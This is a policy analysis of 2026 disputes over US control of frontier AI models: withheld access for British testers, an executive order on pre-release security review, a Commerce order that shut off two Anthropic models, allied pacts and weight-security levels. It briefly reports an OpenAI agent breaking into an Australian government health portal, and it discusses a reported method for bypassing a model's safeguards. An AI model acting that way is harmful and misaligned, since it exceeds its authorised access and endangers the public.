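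The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. He said his staff still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. When an opposition leader asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the withheld model, Burnham said AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

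On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. According to Mint, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

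A senior US official told Politico that the US made the request because it wanted to secure its own systems before American partners received the models, and because the companies were American. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The day before, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The incident showed that a model could cause harm abroad without being stolen.

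The timing leaves some doubt about what happened to Mythos 5.1. Enikos' *ΗΠΑ* reports that Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access, but declined to comment on Politico's story. This is consistent with Anthropic following the White House's request, but doesn't prove that it did. GPT-6 Astra could fit the same policy if US officials reviewed it before the British did, or if the White House made its request later. No public account establishes which of these happened.

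There is some merit in securing American systems first. If a model can find many unknown flaws, a few weeks' head start lets defenders fix the most important ones. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government's vulnerability-monitoring service had cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight. A head start of a few weeks will be too short for an organisation that still needs 50 days.

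Keeping British testers out until the US review ends means fewer people could leak a model or its results during that time, but the testers were not going to publish the models. Britain also loses time to prepare, and the developer may lose a second opinion before release. How much they lose depends on how long the review takes. If CAISI does much of the work, a better-funded British team could end up waiting for a smaller American one that has no permanent leader.

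The White House described it as a request, but the companies had reason to take it seriously because earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Refusing might anger a government with that power, but agreeing would weaken their relationship with British testers who had helped find flaws. The British government replied that no country could tackle the risks alone and that its institute was still working closely with the US and both companies. Officials played down the likely effect.

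In October the White House reinstated the UK's access to new AI models after Narayan lobbied for it, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Narayan said the institute was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had spent weeks talking to the US and the developers to "retain access", and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

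Narayan's announcement does not show whether British testers received Mythos 5.1. The only model he named was Google's, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He also sounded cautious about how long the new access would last, saying in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The companies' agreements with the institute are still voluntary, so another request from Washington could have the same effect.

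### Britain's arrangements with Canada and Norway

The day after Narayan's speech, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that dates from May 2024. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they commit to improving how they share information and to using Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports where appropriate. They will also hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods, and work together on security standards. The announcement sets no deadlines or budget and does not specify which test results either side must disclose.

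The British and Canadian governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Of the two, coordinated evaluations would come closer to joint testing of an unreleased model, but they would probably need the developer's consent. Britain has no major developer of its own, so it cannot promise Canada early access to an American model. A secure intelligence channel will not remove any restrictions that a company or the White House places on what the British institute may share.

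The agreement with Norway is weaker. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 12 November 2026, ministers "committed to explore" cooperation between the British institute and AI Norway. This could involve sharing good practice in security and testing, including through the two countries' national cyber agencies, and exchanging knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The ministers made a firmer promise to remain in regular contact. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and any cooperation depends on each country's laws, policies and resources.

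## The US order of June 2026 on two Anthropic models, and the allies' response

The White House's reported request in September 2026 that British testers wait for new models resembled a procedure that President Trump had set up three months earlier. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, lets the US government examine the AI models most capable of cyberattacks before others do, if their developers agree. Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much harder line with Anthropic, using export law to bar every foreign national from its two newest models. Anthropic then switched both off worldwide. The US government had shown that it could cut off access to American models in an evening, and allied governments spent the summer seeking that access.

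### How the executive order works

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), starts with a classified benchmark that measures what a model can do in cyber operations. Officials set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of the civilian cyber agency. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

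The next steps are voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together.

A developer that wants to give a covered model to a group of hospitals and electricity companies on 1 October could give officials access at the start of September, under rules that protect its secrets. The officials would test the model and could also use it to find and repair flaws in federal systems. The hospitals and electricity companies would get early access next, and the public would come last. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes the 30 days as a period before public release. Under the order, the 30 days come before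 the release to trusted partners, such as these hospitals and companies, so the public might wait longer.

The order does not define a trusted partner or mention allied governments. Its examples of organisations that need better cyber tools are American ones, such as rural hospitals and community banks.

A separate part directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches. The clearinghouse could get warnings to defenders sooner. But the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

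Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump had put off an earlier draft because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. The version he signed states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence to develop or release such models. Christopher Koopman, head of the American think tank the Abundance Institute, objected that companies still cannot opt out of the label. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. But it would struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so before release the label also depends on the developer's cooperation.

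The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme will miss dangers if a major developer declines to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find them. The scheme also creates another place from which high-risk information can leak, because the government collects model details and threat data that the Service warns attackers may target.

### The framework the White House kept private

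Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished on schedule, a White House official said in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and on 4 August they went through it with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The White House had still not published it on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders could not determine, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

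Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the August meetings, who spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed rather than open-weight. It must also be state of the art and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Reviewing a near-final model gives the government more information about what the public will receive but leaves less time to change it.

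The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it was never going to be the right tool for open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. That is a fair point about companies that would not volunteer anyway, but it does not explain why an American developer should be able to avoid review by publishing its weights, which is harder to reverse than the closed releases the framework does cover.

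A White House official defended keeping the document private by saying that unclassified material is not necessarily something to "broadcast" to everyone, according to The Next Web. A commentary in Semafor defends the secrecy more fully, arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has few methods to hide. According to the commentary, the framework's real use is to give American officials a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which they would want to keep private in any case.

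Critics compare the framework with drug approval and car safety testing, where the methods are public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework, wants an agency to do the work "where it can be seen and questioned". Companies that officials did not brief complain that they must decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they have not read.

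Secrecy is easier to justify for the benchmark than for the framework. The benchmark's questions and detailed results need protection for the same reasons as the British institute's, but those reasons do not apply to the framework's rules on who reviews a model, how long the review lasts, who can be a trusted partner or how a company can appeal. The threshold is a harder case, because publishing it would let all developers plan but might also help them keep their models just below it.

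The secrecy also makes coordination with allies harder, because Australia or Canada could hardly adopt the same threshold for their own reviews without knowing what it is. The NSA could share it with its counterparts through existing intelligence channels, but universities in those countries would still not know which models their own governments considered dangerous.

### The order of 12 June, day by day

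On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive work. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had also approved the launch, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

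The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to the administration, Anthropic did not take the concern seriously. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

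At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a government licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, whether abroad or in the US. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not.

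Anthropic could not tell which users the letter covered because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is, but not the customer's nationality. The company therefore disabled both models for all users, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic set out its objections the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter had given no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also said the flaws found with the reported method were minor and that other public models could find them too. The company argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that recalling models over one narrow failure would therefore halt every new frontier release. It supported giving the government power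 to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

The argument about imperfect safeguards is the most important of these, because it doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic's tests. But it holds only if a safeguard failure matters equally in every model. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. A wide enough gap in Fable's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos. The government could reasonably demand stronger safeguards for such a model than for a weaker one, although it would need to show that the gap was wide.

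More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration on 14 June to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington the next day. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other available models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would have to do to get the restrictions lifted.

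Lutnick partly relented on Friday 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter in which he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list. More than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies regained access. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

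On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI had received no export order, but *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, says the company acted under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The wider launch followed on 9 July.

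On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The next day, Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
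| From 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with wider access for American and foreign partners still under discussion when the controls ended |

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests, to stop the reported method. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also interferes more often with harmless programming work. The company also says that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

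Anthropic also promised to give designated US officials early access to any future model that considerably advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, with company staff on hand to help. It promised to tell the government quickly about serious safeguard failures and patterns of misuse, share reports on attackers with it before publishing them, take part in the new clearinghouse, and provide computing power for government research.

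Anthropic had already given the government access to models before release, so these promises mostly extend an existing relationship. But they made the sharing of high-risk information more definite than the executive order had, because the company said what it would report and when. That information all goes to the US government. In the announcement, Anthropic made no similar promise to Britain, Canada or any other ally, although attackers who defeat a model's safeguards can use it against targets in any country.

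Anthropic also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria: how far a method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily other people could find it. According to Anthropic's tests, the method Amazon reported would rate low on the first criterion, because every model Anthropic tried, including weaker ones, could produce the most worrying result. Officials might have disputed that rating in June, but an agreed scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue over before anyone turned off the model.

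### Whether export law reaches a model on a server

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department's way of telling a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials require a licence when goods, software or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

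Both were hard to apply. A customer who types a request to Fable 5 receives an answer, but the model never leaves the servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told industry that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some members thought it lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns specific countries, whereas the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of America's closest allies.

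An essay in the Harvard Law Review says the department probably could not have listed the models as controlled items instead, because the government had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category for new technologies, with published technical limits, so that every developer would know which models concerned the government.

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the controls within weeks, so the case was no longer urgent, but the same claim could be made against a future order.

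The executive order's assurance about licensing gave Anthropic little protection, because it says only that the order's section on frontier models creates no authority to require a licence, and Lutnick relied on different laws. Lawyers can reconcile the two documents, but developers had reason to read the voluntary scheme differently after 12 June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only, which is a slight overstatement because a developer can still release a model without a review. But a company that declines a review now knows that the government might intervene three days after the launch.

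### What the allies lost, and the talks at Evian

Canadian and Australian users lost Fable 5 at the same time as American users. Their position became worse than the Americans' on 26 June, when Lutnick reopened Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations in the US. His exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees, so an Australian engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws, but an Australian government agency that was not on the list could not. After the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give its international Glasswing partners the model, but it said it was still coordinating with the US government over their access. It was evidently unwilling to provide the model without the government's agreement.

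G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still off. Three diplomats told Reuters that delegates had raised a "trusted partners" scheme with US officials, chiefly Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* reports that the scheme would exempt a limited number of partners, which could be countries or companies, from the ban on foreign users.

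If Washington approved France as a country, the French government could decide which banks and hospitals needed the model and would presumably answer for their conduct. If Washington approved companies one by one, American officials would decide whether each French bank got access. No European bank had yet received Mythos, so even a generous exemption would have had to give these banks access for the first time, as well as restore it to those who had lost it.

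The leaders' joint statement fell short of what the private talks had aimed for. The leaders promised closer coordination on AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cyber experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the trusted-partners scheme was still under discussion on the final day. French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks. In Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, he argued that wider access was in Washington's own interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment.

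Later accounts of American policy do not describe a settled way for allies to get access to models. In early August, people briefed on the White House framework could not tell Axios whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. In October, after the dispute over British testing, Conner still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments as an open question. The G7 governments may have worked something out in private after Evian, but it had not produced a public rule that allies could rely on.

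### The Five Eyes statement and the Sydney communiqué

The Five Eyes cyber agencies issued their joint call for faster patching on 22 June, ten days into the shutdown. The advice was sound but awkwardly timed. Anthropic had built Mythos 5 to help defenders find flaws before attackers did, and the US order was keeping it from defenders in all five countries.

The same five countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Their communiqué, published as the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), contains three paragraphs on AI and national security. The ministers "committed to deepen collaboration with industry", including "enabling timely access to frontier models" to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security. They also discussed the characteristics of a model that might need extra government scrutiny,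 and shared lessons from national exercises that rehearsed AI emergencies.

The ministers committed to work with companies, but the communiqué does not require the US government to let those companies serve foreign customers. The ministers did not agree on which models are dangerous or promise that allies would receive them. The communiqué also does not define "timely". An ally could take the word to mean before a model's public release, while an American official could consider access timely if it came after a 30-day review in Washington. The White House's reported request about British testers a month later went against the spirit of the communiqué, though it arguably did not breach the wording.

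The ministers recorded only that they had discussed which models need scrutiny. They published no list of characteristics, no threshold and no timetable for agreeing on either. The discussion could still be useful, because developers would face fewer conflicting demands if the five governments used similar criteria. Australia has no frontier developer, but it could contribute by, for example, identifying which model abilities would most endanger its hospitals or power grid.

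Elsewhere in the communiqué, the ministers call for a "whole-of-society approach" to hostile states, involving governments, technology companies, academia and others. This is closer to a whole-of-community framework than the June statement, which did not mention universities. But the ministers were describing how societies can resist cyberattacks, foreign interference and other threats, and they gave universities and companies no duties over dangerous AI information.

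### The security case against the cost in trust

The administration had good reason to worry about who could use a model like Mythos 5. Anthropic had kept it from the public, and a foreign intelligence service could open an ordinary account for Fable 5 under a false name. If the reported method had unlocked the model's full abilities, each day of delay would have given such a service more time to find flaws in American systems. Mayer Brown, which criticizes the order's legal basis, accepts that facts in the public record support the fear of diversion.

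The evidence about this particular method is much weaker. Anthropic tested eight other models on the most serious finding, and all matched Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer outside the order's reach. If those tests are right, foreign intelligence services could get elsewhere whatever the order denied them. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but its claim is specific enough for government testers to check, and the administration lifted the controls after the company made a fairly narrow repair.

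Nationality was also a poor way to sort users. The test in the letter would have admitted a Chinese agent with a stolen American identity and excluded a British official who had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards. A list of approved organisations is better targeted. Lutnick adopted one after two weeks, but he could have started with one that included allied cyber agencies.

Adding allies to such a list would have raised the risk somewhat. If each of 100 approved organisations had an independent 1% chance of letting an intruder use its account, the chance that at least one did so would be about 63%, rising to about 78% with 50 allied organisations added. These figures are illustrative, but the administration had already accepted most of that risk when it approved the American list. Misuse of an account would also be easier to contain than a theft of weights, because Anthropic could close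 the account on its own servers.

Critics say the order hurt the US more than it helped. It alarmed allies whose cyber capabilities the loss of the models had "stunted", as Axios put it. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) argues that the order also undermined the administration's plan to spread American AI around the world and encouraged governments that want "AI sovereignty", meaning systems they control themselves. RANE's analysts see a risk that Chinese developers will win the customers that US developers lose.

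The order probably did limited damage to cyber defence. Anthropic's partners had had Mythos 5 for only three days when the company switched it off, and its older models kept working. If weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, as Anthropic mainly argued, then defenders could have used those models for that kind of work during the 18 days, which weakens its supporters' case. The loss of Mythos 5 was more serious because, by Anthropic's account, no other model matched it, but few organisations had begun to depend on it.

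The damage to trust probably outlasted the outage. An Australian hospital that builds its security around an American model now has to consider that it could lose the model within two hours because of a letter about someone else's misuse. Its contract with the developer would not help, because the developer must obey its own government. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick explicitly reserved the right to change who had access.

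Europe has responded by planning large computing centres and laws that favour its own suppliers, although critics there say it remains years behind. Most countries cannot afford to train a frontier model, so their realistic course is to accept and manage their dependence on American ones. A government can require hospitals and power companies to keep a second supplier's model ready, and can test in advance whether an older model could do the essential work. These precautions limit the harm from a sudden cut-off, but a second American supplier may not help if Washington restricts several developers at once, as it came close to doing on 26 June.

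An ally could also ask Washington to promise notice before a cut-off, exempt the ally's cyber agency and name an official to hear its appeals. Washington could agree to all of this without revealing its benchmark or giving up its power to stop a dangerous release. It would have to act a little more slowly, and it might fear that a warning would reach the people it wanted to exclude. It could address that concern by warning only the allied cyber agencies, which already handle US secrets.

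## Allied controls on model weights and technical knowledge

The allies that lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 had no standing rule to appeal to. An earlier US rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, had sorted countries by how far the US trusted them with AI technology. The Commerce Department published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. In November 2026 the US and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which covers far more kinds of technology than the rule did, including knowledge, but does not oblige its signatories to do anything in particular.

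### How the AI Diffusion rule worked

Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created the first American export category for model weights. The category covered closed models if training had taken at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers in the weights and the tokens are the short pieces of text that the model learns from. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would have put it just inside the rule. Few if any finished models were that large in January 2025.

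Sending such weights abroad generally required a licence. The main exception was for companies based in the US or in one of 18 close allies, including Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the UK. They could keep the weights in any of these countries if they met security conditions. Most of the world fell into a middle group that needed licences for weights and faced limits on how many advanced chips it could buy. A government in this group could raise its limit by agreeing to bring its security rules closer to America's. The US would normally refuse licences for China, Russia and the other countries under its arms embargoes.

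American officials had picked the 18 allies partly because they already tried to stop sensitive technology from being passed on, so they did not have to pass new laws. But a large cloud company based in one of these countries that wanted general permission to build data centres in the middle group had to keep at least three quarters of its AI computing power in the US and the 18 allies, with no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. The rule also applied to some weights trained abroad on American-designed chips, so a Japanese developer might have needed US permission to send its own model to India.

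Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18. A French company could have stored its weights in Berlin without a licence but would have needed one in Warsaw, although the EU is a single market. The European Commission objected on the day the US announced the rule.

### The exemption for open weights, and the withdrawal

The rule left out open-weight models. Officials judged that the benefits of publishing weights still outweighed the risks, partly because the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. The exemption would no longer make sense if open models caught up. US export regulations also generally exclude publicly available information, so covering published weights would have required a larger change in the law. Under the rule, a developer needed a licence to send a model's weights to a data centre in Warsaw but could publish the same weights online without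 one.

The fixed threshold would also have become outdated. RAND cites figures in which the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched with 10^25 in about 27 months. Officials would have had to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same abilities, and each reduction would have brought more developers under the rule.

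On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It did not give either of the problems above as its reason. The complaint about status looks well founded, because five of the nine partners that later signed the San Francisco Declaration (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had been in the middle group.

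### What applies to weights now

The United States does not appear to have replaced the export category for model weights that the department withdrew. A developer that wants to store a closed model in Warsaw or Abu Dhabi therefore does not normally need a licence for the weights themselves. It must still obey sanctions and the rules on military and intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department can also write to a single company and require a licence, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. Developers therefore have more freedom most of the time, but much less warning when the government objects. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to guard against theft, but this duty does not determine which countries may receive the weights.

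The US still relies mainly on controlling chips. Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that the Commerce Department released a rule on the day the partners signed the declaration. The rule is meant to stop companies based in China and other countries of concern from using advanced American chips in third countries' data centres. This could make it harder for a Chinese company to train a large model, but it would not recover stolen weights, and a company that had learned a better training method could still use it on whatever chips it had.

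### The text of the San Francisco Declaration

The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025. Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US signed it on 15 November 2026. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text, which is about two pages long. The declaration uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence". A footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

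The signatories define sensitive technologies as including "goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and inputs used to produce them", along with the means of production, where these are essential to AI supply chains. An item must also be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it can qualify in either of two ways:

- its "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants;
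- its unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to their economic or national security.

The declaration's wording is broad enough to include most high-risk AI information. A stolen training method is knowledge that could give a rival a military advantage, and weights presumably count as software, although the text does not name them. Unlike the AI Diffusion rule, which covered weights above a threshold that a company could calculate, the declaration sets no threshold, lists no items and does not define "hostile actors", so each government can decide what qualifies.

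The signatories "affirm" that safeguarding AI technologies is a shared endeavour and stress the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, overstated this commitment when it reported that they would work together to stop the theft or smuggling of AI technologies. The word "smuggling" does not appear in the text, and the nearest term, "illicit transfer", is part of a definition. If a Singaporean engineer took a training method to a competitor in a country outside the group, Singapore's own law would still determine whether this was a crime. No clause would require Singapore to make it one, to tell the other nine signatories or to help them investigate.

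The definition also leaves a gap for voluntary releases. It targets unauthorised transfers, but a university that publishes its own discovery, or a company that posts its own weights, has itself authorised the transfer. A government could call such a release "misuse" or say that it needed government authorisation. The text does not clearly support either reading, and it places no duties on universities or companies.

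### Working groups and money

The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, covering policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and AI security and resilience. The last would be the obvious place to discuss weights and training methods. The State Department did not announce which countries would join each group or when the groups would meet. According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), an Emirati state news report, officials discussed what the proposed groups could deliver over the next six months, so the first results might appear around May 2027. The Emirati delegate also discussed the security of AI models with the president of CrowdStrike, an American security company, so companies were present, although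 they did not sign.

The money attached to Pax Silica is for physical goods. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It later invited bids for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million available. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent, and found that the cargo project's public listing gave its estimated total funding as $0. Even a well-funded cargo inspection system would do little to stop someone from copying model weights over the internet.

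Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*, an Italian analysis, calls the political declaration non-binding and notes that it does not divide any productive or technological capacity among the signatories. A shared definition could still be useful, because ten governments that agree knowledge can be sensitive have a reason to compare which knowledge each of them protects. The proposed security group could produce the list of sensitive knowledge that the declaration lacks.

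### Who has joined, and China's objection

Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week, according to A News. There appears to have been no announcement by early December that any of them had signed. The 26 signatories cited in reports are the governments that have signed Pax Silica's founding declaration, a separate text that is also non-binding. The Commission signed that declaration in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

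Europe has hesitated for several reasons. Key4biz reports that officials in Brussels had reservations about vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the possible effects on the EU's freedom to regulate. Its analysis also warns that European governments could end up coordinating restrictions without guaranteed access to the technology they help to protect. That fear is reasonable after the June order, and the declaration doesn't guarantee access even to its current signatories. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France went further and saw the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

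China objected the day after the signing. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed dividing countries by ideology or "forming exclusive groupings", in remarks quoted by Tseng. The declaration does not name China, and the State Department said when it launched Pax Silica that it did not mean to isolate any country. But the group has published no criteria for admitting outsiders, so Mao had a point about exclusivity. Her principle is less helpful in deciding what to withhold, because treating AI as a shared asset does not mean that everyone should have a detailed record of how a model carried out a cyberattack.

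China launched its own grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026, and membership has grown to 37 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard. Kazakhstan belongs to both this organisation and Pax Silica. Within days of signing the San Francisco text, Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister promoted practical cooperation with China on AI in health care and manufacturing. These contacts need not expose secrets, but they show that some signatories would resist a security standard that required them to cut technical ties with China.

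### Five levels of protection for weights

Whatever agreements governments sign, the protection has to happen inside companies and data centres. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), set out five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should probably stop. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same categories of attacker to define five levels for algorithmic insights. Each level includes the measures of the one below.

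| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's approximate resources | What the level adds for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic security |
| 2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Good business practice, with access for those who need to know |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Formal classification, insider-threat programmes, separated networks, checks on suppliers |
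| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated facilities, intensive vetting, limits on travel, communication and remote work |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable agencies | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Stricter forms of the same measures, probably with government help |

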